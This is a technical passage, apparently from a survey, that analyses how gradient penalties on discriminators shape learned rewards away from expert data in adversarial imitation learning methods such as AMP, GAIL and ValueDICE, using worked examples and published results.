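The reward is flat at a score of 1, even if the score itself is steep there. But when the policy matches the clips, the score should be near 0, and half of any remaining slope in the score passes into the reward.

The account also assumes that the policy can get close to the clips, which is doubtful in AMP. Peng and colleagues point out that a simulated body may be physically unable to reproduce a human actor's transitions. The task reward can also pull the policy away from the clips by design. A character that must reach a target will sometimes turn or stop in ways that no clip contains. The policy then settles on a compromise at some distance from the expert data, where the score may be steep even if it is flat at the clips.

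Overfitting is another possible explanation, but a penalty at clip samples is an odd remedy for it. With about 50 transitions to memorise, the discriminator could form a narrow peak at each one and output −1 everywhere else. The gradient is 0 at the top of a smooth peak, so the penalty does not act on a peak centred on its sample, however narrow it is. The penalty can help only indirectly, because the peaks are never perfectly centred and the same weights shape the output elsewhere.

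Alternatively, the penalty may help mainly by making the discriminator less certain overall. In the straight-line example, it helped by keeping the policy's score above −1, where rewards still differ. Logging the scores of policy samples in runs with and without the penalty would help separate these explanations. If the unpenalised scores sit near −1 from early in training, lost reward is the likely cause, but if they swing around 0, the chase is more likely.

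### An information bottleneck and a rare comparison

Three years before AMP, many of the same researchers had combined motion imitation with an R1-type penalty and briefly tried another sampling location. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop a discriminator from becoming too accurate. In their method, an encoder turns each input into a noisy code of 128 numbers, and the discriminator receives only this code.

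A constraint limits how much information the code can carry. The divergence between the code's distribution and a standard Gaussian, averaged over equal numbers of expert and policy samples, must stay below a budget, which was 0.5 in the motion experiments. The program raises the constraint's weight when the average exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. With a tight enough budget, the codes for expert and policy samples must overlap, so the discriminator cannot separate them perfectly.

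The experiments used PPO and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ to train a simulated humanoid on five motions, each from a single demonstration of about 100 samples. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians over three random seeds.

| Regulariser | Back flip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
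| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The penalty reduced the error on all five motions, by 16% to 40%. The bottleneck alone did considerably better than the penalty alone on every motion except running, where they were about equal. Adding the penalty to the bottleneck reduced the error further on four motions and increased it on the back flip, though by less than the spread between seeds. Peng and colleagues regard the two as complementary, with the bottleneck preventing gradients from vanishing and the penalty preventing them from exploding.

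A lower error can mean fewer falls rather than a closer imitation, because the episode stops if the character's torso touches the ground, and every remaining step then counts as an error of $\pi$ radians. A character that copied the clip perfectly for 16 seconds of a 20-second test and then fell would score about 0.63, almost the same as the penalised back flip.

Even so, the bottleneck's advantage fits the idea that a discriminator's certainty is a large part of the problem. The bottleneck limits how well the discriminator can separate policy samples from expert samples, without penalising the slope, and it applies to both kinds of sample.

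Peng and colleagues report in one sentence of an appendix that applying the gradient penalty to both real and generated samples performed worse than applying it to real samples alone. They give no numbers and do not say which task they tested, which matters because the paper also covers image generation and maze navigation. They also do not say whether they adjusted the penalty's weight. Penalising a second set of samples at the same weight adds regularisation, so the worse performance could have come from the amount of penalty rather than its location.

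Still, the result is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found in their image experiments, where R1 alone diverged and adding R2 fixed it. A plausible reason is that a policy uses the discriminator differently from an image generator. The generator follows the discriminator's gradient at its own samples, so an exploding gradient there does immediate damage. But a policy learns by comparing the rewards of its own samples, and R2 pushes the discriminator to be flat around those samples. If the unnamed task was motion imitation, this would explain why the extra penalty did harm.

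### How later systems use the penalty

Robotics researchers adopted AMP's recipe largely unchanged. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a four-legged robot on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. They kept the least-squares loss, the reward, the penalty at dataset transitions and the weight of 10, and repeated the overshooting argument. Their formula takes the gradient with respect to $\phi$, which meant the features in AMP but means the network's weights in their notation, so the formula as printed penalises the wrong gradient. This seems to be a slip in notation, because they describe the penalty in terms of slopes on the real data.

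Much else about the training changed. Each round collected 126,720 policy transitions, about 30 times as many as in AMP, and trained the discriminator on that batch for five passes. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35. The resulting policy worked on the physical robot and changed gait with speed, pacing at 0.8 metres per second and trotting at 1.7. In simulation it used less energy for the distance travelled than a policy with a hand-designed reward of 13 style terms. A policy with no style reward moved by vibrating its legs violently. These comparisons support the style reward as a whole but do not isolate the penalty's contribution. They do show that training with a penalty weight of 10 at the dataset samples can produce good results on a new body.

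*PMP* (Bae, Won and colleagues, 2023) gave each part of a character's body its own discriminator and its own clips, so that a character could, for example, climb stairs while carrying a ball in its arms. They returned to cross-entropy and the reward $-\log(1-D)$. Their penalty is the squared gradient norm at each part's own demonstrations, averaged over all the discriminators. They say it is meant to stop the discriminator from departing from the distribution of the demonstrations, which is a vaguer reason than AMP's. They also use weight decay against overfitting.

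Even with weight decay and a penalty at every discriminator's expert samples, the policy's own samples could still earn too little reward to learn from. The system multiplies the rewards of the separate parts, so one very confident discriminator can bring the whole style reward close to zero. With eight discriminators at $D=0.5$, the product of the rewards is about 0.05, and with all eight at 0.1 it is about $10^{-8}$. Bae and colleagues countered this by randomly mixing in trajectories for individual parts, with a probability of 0.1 for each part. Without this mixing, the character failed to reproduce the details of a hopping walk.

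The published weights look similar but are hard to compare, so the last column below divides the coefficient of the squared gradient norm by the coefficient of the classification loss.

| Method | Classification loss | Penalised samples | Relative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, Peng and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Expert | 0.5 |
| AMP, Peng and colleagues | Least squares | Expert | 5 |
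| Quadruped, Escontrela and colleagues | Least squares | Expert | 5 |
| Body parts, Bae and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Expert, for each part | 1 |

AMP's score is roughly $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that a cross-entropy discriminator would give, so its slope is twice the slope of $p$. Because the penalty squares the slope, a coefficient of 5 on the score is equivalent to 20 on the probability. The classification losses also differ. If the two sources are identical and $p$ moves from 0.5 by a small amount $\delta$, AMP's least-squares loss rises by $8\delta^2$ and cross-entropy by $4\delta^2$. After adjusting for this difference, AMP's penalty is about ten times as strong as the part-based system's if the part-based penalty acts on the probability, as its formula states. If the code differentiates the logit instead, the part-based penalty is about 1.6 times as strong as AMP's.

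In recent work the penalty has become a background detail. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the original AMP with cross-entropy. They note that implementations may add a gradient penalty or a limit on the logits, but leave both out of their formulas as unrelated to their contribution. Their method adds a second network, an adapter, that adjusts the AMP discriminator's logit to suit the current task, for instance by favouring running clips when a target is far away. The adapter raised the average return on all five of their simulated tasks.

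The adapter shows how a penalty can lose its hold on the reward. The policy's reward depends on the combined logit, whose slope is

$$\nabla_x l_{\text{base}}+\lambda_{\text{res}}\nabla_x\Delta l$$

where $\Delta l$ is the adapter's output and $\lambda_{\text{res}}$ sets its strength. A penalty on the base discriminator limits only the first term. The printed loss for the adapter has two classification terms and nothing that limits its slope, so the combined reward could be steep at a clip sample where the base discriminator is perfectly flat.

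Mo and colleagues also duplicated only the walking clips in the dataset, up to 100 times, and AMP's return on a target-reaching task fell from 408 to 361. The most obvious explanation is that the discriminator learned to favour walking over other motions. But where an implementation draws its penalty points only from the expert clips, the duplication also moves almost all of those points to walking, so the discriminator's slope around running or turning is barely penalised. The experiment does not separate the two effects. A simple way to do so would be to draw the penalty points evenly across the kinds of motion while leaving the classification batches unbalanced.

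## What each sampling choice implies for rewards away from the data

In an example with one expert sample and one policy sample, simple algebra shows what each choice of penalty points determines about the reward and what it leaves open. Let the input $x$ be how far a walking robot's speed falls short of the expert's, so a negative $x$ means the robot is faster. The expert sample is at $x=0$ and the policy sample is at $x=2$. The score $f$ is higher for more expert-like inputs. The calculations assume $f$ can take any shape. Real networks can't quite do that, so results from trained networks have to be judged separately.

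### The best score under each penalty

**WGAN-GP.** The Wasserstein loss here is $f(2)-f(0)$, and the penalty points spread evenly over the segment from 0 to 2. Let $g(x)=-f'(x)$ be the rate at which the score falls as $x$ increases. The total drop from the expert to the policy is then twice the average of $g$, so the full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U[0,2]}\big[-2g(x)+\lambda(|g(x)|-1)^2\big]$$

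Each point contributes separately, so the best $g$ minimises the bracket at every point. Setting the derivative to zero for positive $g$ gives $-2+2\lambda(g-1)=0$, or

$$g=1+\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=10$, the slope is 1.1 along the whole segment and the score drops by 2.2. (A negative $g$ does worse: its best value is −0.9, where the bracket is 1.9 instead of −2.1.)

The slope exceeds the target of 1 because the penalty discourages larger slopes but doesn't forbid them. For samples a distance $\ell$ apart, the same calculation gives a best slope of $1+\ell/(2\lambda)$. This would be 2.35 at 27 units, the typical distance between two independent 376-dimensional states in the earlier example.

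**Zero-centred interpolation.** The bracket becomes $-2g+\lambda g^2$, so the best slope is $1/\lambda=0.1$ and the score drops by 0.2. The score is the same straight line as with the one-centred penalty, at one eleventh of the scale. If the score is the whole reward, behaviour on the segment ranks the same under both penalties, but if the score is added to a fixed task reward, the zero-centred version would count for much less.

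R1 penalizes the gradient only at the expert sample, so the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}f'(0)^2$. The curve $f(x)=-cx^2$ is flat at 0, so it incurs no penalty, and its Wasserstein loss is $-4c$. Increasing $c$ lowers the loss without limit, so there is no finite optimum.

Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in AMP by giving the score fixed targets of 1 and −1. The loss is then

$$(D(0)-1)^2+(D(2)+1)^2+\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}D'(0)^2$$

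All three terms are squares, so the loss reaches its minimum of 0 exactly when $D(0)=1$, $D(2)=-1$ and $D'(0)=0$. Every curve that meets these conditions is optimal. The table shows AMP's style reward for four of them at three inputs without data. All four give a reward of 1 at the expert sample and 0 at the policy sample.

| Optimal curve under R1 | Reward at $x=-1$ | Reward at $x=1$ | Reward at $x=4$ |
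|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle: $1-x^2/2$ | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Wave: $\cos(\pi x/2)$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Cliff near the expert: 1 up to 0.1, −1 from 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff near the policy: 1 up to 1.8, −1 from 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**R2** penalises only the policy sample, so by symmetry its results mirror those of R1. The Wasserstein loss again has no finite optimum, because $f(x)=c(2-x)^2$ is flat at 2 and its loss, $-4c$, falls without limit as $c$ grows. With least-squares targets, every curve with $D(0)=1$, $D(2)=-1$ and $D'(2)=0$ is optimal. Using R1 and R2 together rules out the gentle curve, which has a slope of −2 at the policy sample, but still allows the wave and both cliffs.

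The R1 and R2 results with least-squares targets depend on the penalty as well as the loss. With the same loss and a zero-centred penalty on the segment between the samples ($\lambda=10$), the only optimal curve between them is a straight line from $1/6$ to $-1/6$. The choice of penalty also matters with cross-entropy. A WGAN-GP penalty on the logit gives an optimal slope of about 1.03, but with R1 alone the logits at the two samples can move apart without limit.

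### Between the samples

The segment penalties strongly discourage steep drops in the score. If the whole drop of 2.2 happened within a tenth of a unit, the WGAN-GP term would rise from 0.1 to 230. R1 and R2 do not penalise a steep drop that lies away from the samples they are applied to.

*Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a thought experiment in which the expert always moves at a velocity of 2 and the policy at 1.9, with everything else the same. The paper argues that GAIL's discriminator would still give the policy a low reward. The example also shows how the penalties differ. If a penalty keeps the logit's slope at about 1 along the segment between the two velocities, their logits can differ by only about 0.1. R1 would allow a least-squares score to fall from 1 to −1 over the same distance.

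Real batches contain many samples, whose segments overlap in some places and are sparse in others. Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, work out what the one-sided WGAN-GP penalty does in this case. They prove that it solves a transport problem in which moving probability through a crowded place costs extra. In the notation used here, the best slope at a point exceeds 1 by

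$$\frac{w(x)}{2\lambda\,\sigma(x)}$$

where $w$ is the amount of probability that flows through the point and $\sigma$ is the density of penalty points there. In the two-sample example, $w=1$ and $\sigma=1/2$, which gives the excess of 0.1. If some stretch had a tenth of that density, the slope there would be 2. So even between the expert and the policy, the penalty limits the slope less tightly where few penalty points fall. The theorem assumes smooth densities rather than individual samples, so it describes training data only approximately.

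Trained networks show a similar contrast between penalties. Thanh-Tung and colleagues trained small discriminators on samples from two Gaussian distributions and plotted their outputs across the plane. Penalising the gradient only at the samples left the output almost flat at the data and very steep elsewhere, much as training without a penalty did. WGAN-GP gave a smoother surface, and a zero-centred penalty at interpolated points came closest to the theoretical optimum. This is a single two-dimensional toy problem, but it shows that gradient descent does find steep solutions when the penalty allows them.

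### Beyond the expert

No term in the loss involves inputs below 0, so under WGAN-GP the score can keep rising past the expert, level off or fall without changing the loss. If it keeps rising in a straight line, $f(-1)$ is 1.1 above the expert's score, and a robot that walks too fast gets a higher reward than one that copies the expert exactly.

A straight continuation is a plausible default for a network with rectified linear units. Its output changes slope only where one of its linear pieces ends, and nothing in the loss puts such a boundary at the expert sample. In the cross-entropy version of the example, continuing the line gives the following values of $-\log(1-D)$:

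| Input | Reward |
|---|---|
| Policy sample, $x=2$ | 0.31 |
| Expert sample, $x=0$ | 1.33 |
| Beyond the expert, $x=-1$ | 2.17 |

R1 removes the slope at the expert sample, which removes the immediate incentive to overshoot. The size of the flat region depends on the curvature. If the second derivative has magnitude at most $\kappa$ within a distance $r$ of the expert, the slope there is at most $\kappa r$ in magnitude and the score differs from the expert's by at most $\kappa r^2/2$. The gentle curve in the table has $\kappa=1$, so its score stays within 0.1 of the expert's for about 0.45 units. With a curvature of 10,000, that distance is about 0.0045 units. R1 is zero in both cases because it contains no second derivative with respect to the input.

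In AMP, the style reward peaks at a score of 1, which gives some further protection, but this protection weakens as the policy's behaviour gets closer to the clips. The optimal score on both is then near 0, so an input that scores 0.5 gets a higher reward than either.

A policy sample on the far side of the expert would make the reward fall on that side too. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* gives an example with a real sample at 0 and generated samples at −1 and 1. Between the generated samples, the only optimal function, up to a constant, is $1-|x|$, which peaks at the real sample. A smooth network has to round off that peak, so its slope passes through 0 near the real sample. The two-sided penalty discourages this rounding, while the one-sided penalty allows it.

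### Beyond the policy

Extending the WGAN-GP solution in a straight line helps for inputs above 2. The score $f(3)$ is then 1.1 below the policy's, so a policy that strays further from the expert is still rewarded for moving back. The same extrapolation misleads a policy that has moved beyond the expert.

But the loss does not require that continuation either. The wave in the earlier table is optimal under R1, R2 or both, yet it gives full reward at $x=4$, twice as far from the expert as the policy sample.

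R2 pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero at the policy sample. The curve $D(x)=(2-x)^2/2-1$, for example, is one of R2's optimal solutions. If exploration takes the policy from 2 to 1.9, the style reward on this curve rises only from 0 to 0.005. On the gentle curve from the R1 table, the same move raises it to 0.19. R1 allows a slope at the policy sample but does not guarantee one, since the cliffs in the table are also flat there.

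### Off the segment

Suppose the input has a second coordinate $y$, such as the robot's sideways lean, and both samples have $y=0$. On the segment between them, any sideways slope adds to the gradient norm without widening the gap between the expert's score and the policy's. So the best score under WGAN-GP has no sideways slope there. Away from the segment, however, it can curve in any way. For instance,

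$$f(x,y)=-1.1x+cy^2$$

is optimal for every value of $c$. With $c=5$, a robot that matches the expert's speed but leans one unit to the side scores 5 above the expert. With $c=-5$, it scores 5 below. The data and the penalty are the same in both cases.

More samples do not close this gap. An expert dataset of 500 points and a buffer of 100,000 policy samples have 50 million line segments between them, but a finite number of segments has zero volume in two or more dimensions, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution will almost surely miss them all.

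In high dimensions, the segment between two samples usually passes far from other states. In the example of independent 376-dimensional states, which are about 27 units apart, a third state is about 24 units from the nearest point on the segment between two others, so it is not much closer to the segment than to the samples themselves. Real robot states are less scattered because their coordinates depend on one another.

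The policy's samples change during training, so the segments cover more of the space over time. If the network is smooth, the slope limit can also hold at inputs near the segments. Neither effect guarantees the limit across the whole space, because the penalty enforces it only at the current points and the network can change everywhere else.

### What a slope limit can guarantee

The general principle is that a slope limit bounds the difference between two rewards only if it holds along a whole path joining the two inputs. If the path has length $\ell$ and the gradient norm is at most $k$ at every point on it, then

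$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le k\ell$$

The difference in score between two points is the integral of the slope along a path between them, as Thanh-Tung and colleagues write it for a pair of samples. If a limit on the slope fails on even a short stretch of the path, the score can change by any amount there.

The limit on how much two postures' scores can differ depends on the length of the controlled path between them, not their straight-line distance. Two postures might be 1 unit apart but have an unpenalised region between them. If the only controlled path around that region is 10 units long, their scores can differ by up to $10k$.

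The average penalty over a segment also bounds the difference between the scores at its ends. If the squared gradient norm averages $m$ over a segment of length $\ell$, the scores differ by at most $\ell\sqrt{m}$. If the WGAN-GP term averages $p$ before weighting, they differ by at most $\ell(1+\sqrt{p})$. In the two-sample example, $m$ and $p$ are both 0.01 for their respective penalties, and the bounds of 0.2 and 2.2 equal the drops found above. However, a training program normally reports an average over many segments, which can be low even if a few segments contain steep drops. R1 and R2 give no such bound because they penalize gradients only at isolated points, not along a segment.

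The principle also applies only to differences between scores, not to their absolute level. Adding 100 to the score everywhere changes neither the Wasserstein loss nor any of the penalties, but if the score were the reward, it would strongly encourage a policy to prolong its episodes. Cross-entropy and least-squares losses do set the level, but only where there are samples.

A slope limit therefore cannot ensure that unfamiliar states score low. Suppose the slope is at most 1 everywhere, which is a stronger guarantee than any sampled penalty provides. A state 27 units from the expert could still score anywhere from 27 below the expert to 27 above. Close to the expert, the limit can even keep a bad state from scoring as low as it should. If the robot is certain to fall once it reaches a state half a unit from the expert, that state still cannot score more than 0.5 below the expert.

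Blondé and colleagues report that how consistently the reward satisfied the slope limit strongly predicted how well the agent imitated. This is evidence that smoothness matters for learning, but it does not show whether the reward is too high or too low in unfamiliar states.

### Learned rewards measured off the data

Two papers examine the rewards that trained imitation discriminators assign away from the expert data. Both propose alternatives to the usual discriminator, which gave the researchers reason to look for its faults.

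*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) uses a toy problem in which the state and the next state are each a single number, so the whole reward function can be plotted. The researchers trained a GAIL-style discriminator on 25,000 expert transitions that follow a noisy sine curve. Its reward dropped sharply as soon as the input left the curve, while the reward from their own method, which builds the discriminator from a diffusion model, fell more gradually. The settings listed for the GAIL-style discriminator include no gradient penalty, so the plot shows what can happen without one, but it doesn't show how adding one would change the reward.

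Diwan and colleagues perturbed expert transitions by increasing amounts and recorded the scores AMP's discriminator gave them during training on a walking task. On average the scores fell with distance from the data, but at every distance the standard deviation was large compared with the mean, so the score for any one unfamiliar transition was unreliable.

Their settings list a gradient penalty coefficient of 5, and they ran AMP unchanged for this test. The result fits the worked example, in which R1 leaves the score undetermined away from the expert. It doesn't show that the penalty's location caused the spread, because they didn't test any other location. Random perturbations also produce many physically impossible transitions, which a policy might never reach.

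In another test, they froze policies at three stages of training and trained a fresh discriminator against each. Accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and the gradient of $D$ fell rapidly towards 0. It looks like $D$ became flat near both sets of samples and steep only between them, but $D$ was a probability in this test, so its logit could still have been steep at those samples.

### New policy samples as a correction

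The main reply to these points is that adversarial training keeps updating the reward as the policy learns. If the policy finds a region where the discriminator's score is too high, its samples from that region become new negative examples, and the next discriminator updates lower the score there.

In the worked example, suppose the score continues in a straight line past the expert and the policy follows it to $x=-1$, so that half of the negative samples are now at −1 and half at 2. Solving the WGAN-GP problem again gives a score that peaks at the expert, with a slope of 1.1 on the policy's original side and 1.05 on the new side. The new sample changes the score at −1 from 1.1 above the expert's to 1.05 below it, which no choice of penalty point in the original example could do.

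Diwan and colleagues show this process in a small maze. At several stages of training, they plotted the discriminator's output for the states reachable from one fixed state. The output kept changing because the discriminator tends to lower its score wherever the policy currently goes. They present this as a defect, since the policy has to learn from a changing reward, but lowering these scores is also how the discriminator corrects overrated states.

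*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* offers indirect evidence that the correction matters. It warns that a policy can exploit a reward model trained only on expert data and then frozen, and its own version of this approach learned poorly on most tasks. In a test on two tasks, removing the loss that uses the agent's samples as negatives made the full method fail to learn. These experiments use a diffusion model instead of the usual discriminator, so they support using negative samples in general, not any particular penalty.

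The correction works best when the policy can reach the overrated region repeatedly, the discriminator trains on recent samples, and the policy changes slowly enough for the discriminator to adjust. The overrated regions don't have to be identified in advance, because training moves the policy toward them.

### When the correction is too slow

A replay buffer dilutes new samples with old ones. This is a modest problem in AMP because a new round supplies about 4% of a full buffer, or about ten of the 256 policy samples in each discriminator batch. The baseline discriminators in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* used buffers of a million transitions and batches of 64. If the buffer is full and a policy spends 1,000 steps in an overrated region, only about one batch in 16 contains a sample from that region.

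In the worked example, dilution delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. If a fraction $p$ of the negative samples are at −1, the best slope on that side is 1.05 for any $p$ above zero, because the classification term and the number of penalty points shrink at the same rate as $p$ falls. But correcting the score improves the loss by only about $2.2p$, or about 0.002 when $p=0.001$, so the discriminator changes slowly.

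Replay can also change the reward where the expert and the policy overlap. Suppose a region contains 1% of the expert's samples and 1% of the buffer, but the current policy now spends half its time there. If the discriminator is trained on the buffer, its optimal logit in that region is 0, which gives a reward of 0.69 with $-\log(1-D)$. If it were trained on samples from the current policy, the optimal logit would be $\log(0.01/0.5)=-3.9$ and the reward would be 0.02. Training on the buffer therefore keeps the reward in this region too high to push the policy out until the buffer contains enough recent samples.

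The sample weights that Kostrikov and colleagues left out would fix this in principle. *Learning from Guided Play* (2021), which trains a separate discriminator for each of several tasks, includes the weights in its formula but also omits them in practice. In the example above, each sample from the overvisited region would need a weight of 50, so a few samples would dominate the loss.

A small buffer has the opposite weakness. Once the policy leaves a region, its old samples eventually drop out, and then nothing keeps the discriminator's score low there. The discriminator may overrate the region again, and the policy may return. AMP's buffer takes in new samples and drops old ones fairly quickly. A penalty at the expert samples does not help preserve what the discriminator learned elsewhere.

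The discriminator sees few samples of states that the policy rarely reaches. If the policy reaches a state once in 10,000 steps, a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains about ten examples of it, and a batch of 256 includes one only about every 39 updates. This often does little harm, because a reward that the policy seldom collects has little effect on its total reward. If the policy learns to reach the state more often, it also supplies more negative samples. Misleading rewards are a bigger problem in states that are rare but important, such as the moments after a robot trips. They may persist through most of training because the policy seldom visits those states.

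Policy samples also correct the score in only one direction. They all have the same negative label, so visiting a region tends to lower its score and never directly raises it. Suppose the R1 discriminator has learned the cliff near the expert, with a score of −1 from 0.2 onwards. A policy that moves from 2 to 1 has improved, but its new samples only reinforce the score of −1. Nearby expert samples or a penalty along the segment could raise the score, but more exploration by the policy would not.

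## Rewards that are frozen or learned offline

In adversarial training, a policy that moves into an overrated region generates the samples that later lower the region's score. Some methods lose this correction because they fix the reward before the policy starts learning, or learn both from a fixed dataset. With a fixed reward, the critic doesn't have to track a changing reward, and the same reward can be used for many tasks. But an overrated region stays overrated, and the policy can learn to stay there.

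### A slope limit without correction

In the walking-robot example, $x$ is how far the robot's speed falls short of the expert's. If discriminator training ends with the logit $h = 1-x$, the slope has size 1 everywhere, so a WGAN-GP penalty on the logit is zero at every point, not just the sampled ones.

| Input | Logit | Reward $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy samples, $x=2$ | −1 | 0.31 |
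| Expert, $x=0$ | 1 | 1.31 |
| Unseen, $x=-3$ | 4 | 4.02 |

A robot that moves much faster than the expert earns three times the expert's reward. With the discriminator frozen, the robot keeps earning that reward for the rest of training. Capping the reward at 1.31 would remove the incentive to go faster, but a robot moving at any speed above the expert's would then earn as much as the expert.

A frozen reward can also fail without extrapolating linearly, because optimisation favours states with positive errors. Suppose the expert scores 2, and 1,000 unfamiliar states should each score 0 but have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 23 of those states will outscore the expert, and the highest score among them will be about 3.2. Optimisation can then steer the policy towards any of these 23 states that it can reach.

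In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen reward. They trained a policy and an AMP discriminator together, then froze the discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the same task.

| Test | Measure | AMP | Frozen AMP discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target in 12 styles | Style accuracy | 0.962 | 0.205 |
| Reaching a target in 12 styles | Task return | 0.874 | 0.771 |
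| Steering | Task return | 0.634 | 0.243 |
| Copying six single clips | Position error, metres | 0.046 | 0.246 |

A separate classifier judged the style. For the "aeroplane" style, the new policies reached the target as well as AMP's did, but the classifier never recognised the style. The discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policies trained, which suggests that they were exploiting its errors. In steering, training without a style reward gave a return of 0.901, and the frozen reward did much worse.

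A likely cause is that adversarial training leaves the discriminator specialised in separating the clips from the final policy's samples. A new policy starts by stumbling and falling, and the discriminator may not have trained on such motions for a long time. AMP's usual penalty acts only at clip samples, so it does not constrain the scores of these motions. The comparison varies whether the discriminator keeps learning but keeps the penalty the same, so it can't show whether another penalty would have made the frozen reward safer.

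### Estimating the expert's support

Random expert distillation (RED) is a better candidate for freezing because it is designed to set the reward's level directly. It trains a network on the expert data to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network should make small errors on inputs like the expert's and larger errors elsewhere. The reward falls as the error grows, so unfamiliar behaviour should receive little reward.

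Blondé and colleagues explain that their RED agents stalled after learning to stay upright because the reward barely increased once an agent was fairly similar to the expert. For example, suppose the reward is $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the prediction error. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that stands still with an error of 0.05 earns about 951, and one that runs like the expert with an error of 0.01 earns about 990. Running adds only 4%, and an agent that falls while learning to run loses far more.

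The scale of the error matters a great deal. With errors 20 times as large, the same two agents would earn 368 and 819. RED's official implementation uses a different scale for each task, spanning four orders of magnitude. Blondé and colleagues replaced these scales with a running estimate of the error's standard deviation, so RED might have done better with hand-tuned scales.

The penalised adversarial reward did much better than RED, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient penalty, because the adversarial reward was also updated throughout training. It does show that a reward can be low in unfamiliar states and still be too flat near the expert to give the policy much guidance.

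### Rewards hidden inside a value function

Most adversarial methods train one network to compare the expert with the policy and another to predict long-run reward. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) merges these steps. Its method, ValueDICE, learns a value function $\nu$ directly from the objective that matches the two distributions. The reward is only implicit. Up to its sign, it is

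$$\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\nu(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state. IQ-Learn, a method from 2021, likewise learns a Q-function and recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state.

A gradient penalty on such a network limits the slope of the value, which can be very different from the reward's slope. Suppose a state-action pair is a single number $x$, the value is $\nu(x)=x$ and $\gamma=0.99$. If the pair never changes, the implied reward is $x-0.99x=0.01x$. If its sign flips at every step, the implied reward is $x+0.99x=1.99x$. The reward's slope is about 200 times larger in the second case, although the value's slope is 1 in both.

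If $\nu$ is $L$-Lipschitz and the map from one pair to the next is $M$-Lipschitz, the reward's slope is at most $L(1+\gamma M)$. A target norm of 1 therefore constrains a value network differently than it does a discriminator, and the size of the difference depends on the environment.

*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) identifies other problems with ValueDICE. ValueDICE's objective contains the logarithm of an average, and estimates of it from small batches are biased. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the logarithm of its average is $\log 5=1.61$, but estimates from single samples average $\frac12(\log1+\log9)=1.10$. The gradients have a similar bias. When there are few demonstrations, ValueDICE also adds replay-buffer samples to its objective, which changes the distributions it matches.

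SoftDICE replaces this objective with one that needs no samples beyond the demonstrations. Sun and colleagues report that it recovered the expert's policy from a single demonstration trajectory and outperformed ValueDICE in sample efficiency on standard simulated tasks. So imitation can work without any new negative samples. However, they compared whole methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of a gradient penalty on either one.

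Offline learning still has to evaluate actions that may not appear in the dataset, because the term $\nu(s',a')$ uses the policy's choice of $a'$. If the network overrates such an action, the error enters the value of the previous state, and offline training cannot correct it by trying the action. Limiting the network's slope makes the possible error depend on distance from the data. Blondé and colleagues point to earlier work that estimates a policy's return from a fixed dataset under similar smoothness assumptions. The bounds in that work on the estimator's bias and variance widen as the dataset becomes more dispersed.

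### Lowering the reward away from the data

A slope limit can be more useful when combined with pessimism, which means deliberately lowering the reward for unfamiliar inputs. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest expert sample $e$, and subtract $c\,d(x)$ from the score. If the original score $f$ is $k$-Lipschitz, then

$$f(x)-c\,d(x)\le f(e)+(k-c)\,d(x)$$

If $c$ is at least $k$, no unfamiliar input can score higher than its nearest expert sample. For the frozen logit $1-x$, the slope limit $k$ is 1. With $c=0.5$, the unseen speed still scores 2.5, above the expert's 1. With $c=1.5$, it scores −0.5, and the old policy sample at $x=2$ scores −4, so the policy's score rises as it approaches the expert from either side.

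This guarantee holds only if the slope is limited along the whole path from $e$ to $x$, and the distance depends on the input's units. Pessimism also penalises useful behaviour that the expert never showed, such as recovering from a push.

Many methods replace distance with an estimate of uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several reward networks trained on the same data. This works only where the networks' predictions differ. If they all extrapolate along the same straight line, they will all assign a similarly high reward to the robot at $x=-3$.

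Another option is to add artificial negative samples before freezing the reward. In one dimension, a negative sample at $x=-1$ would correct the incentive to speed up, but a Humanoid state and action together have 393 dimensions, so the researcher has to guess which regions the policy might exploit. Samples placed close to the expert can also label good behaviour as bad.

Blondé and colleagues add a pessimistic adjustment, called PURPLE, to the learned reward in their own off-policy method. The adjustment covers a large class of reward-shaping methods. They report that it makes their method provably more robust, and they give an example of its benefit. Robustness in their theory refers to the Lipschitz continuity of the value function, so these guarantees do not ensure that unfamiliar states score low. Any guarantee that relies on their incorrect bound for the value function would also need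 the correction described earlier.

Even a simple pessimistic adjustment can have unwanted effects. Suppose it multiplies the reward $r$ by a factor $\kappa(x)$ between 0 and 1. The new slope is

$$\nabla(\kappa r)=\kappa\nabla r+r\nabla\kappa$$

Multiplying the reward by a factor that changes abruptly can make the reward steeper. A factor between 0 and 1 also raises negative rewards instead of lowering them. If $r=\log D=-4.61$, a factor of 0.5 raises it to −2.30, which favours the inputs the factor was meant to discourage.

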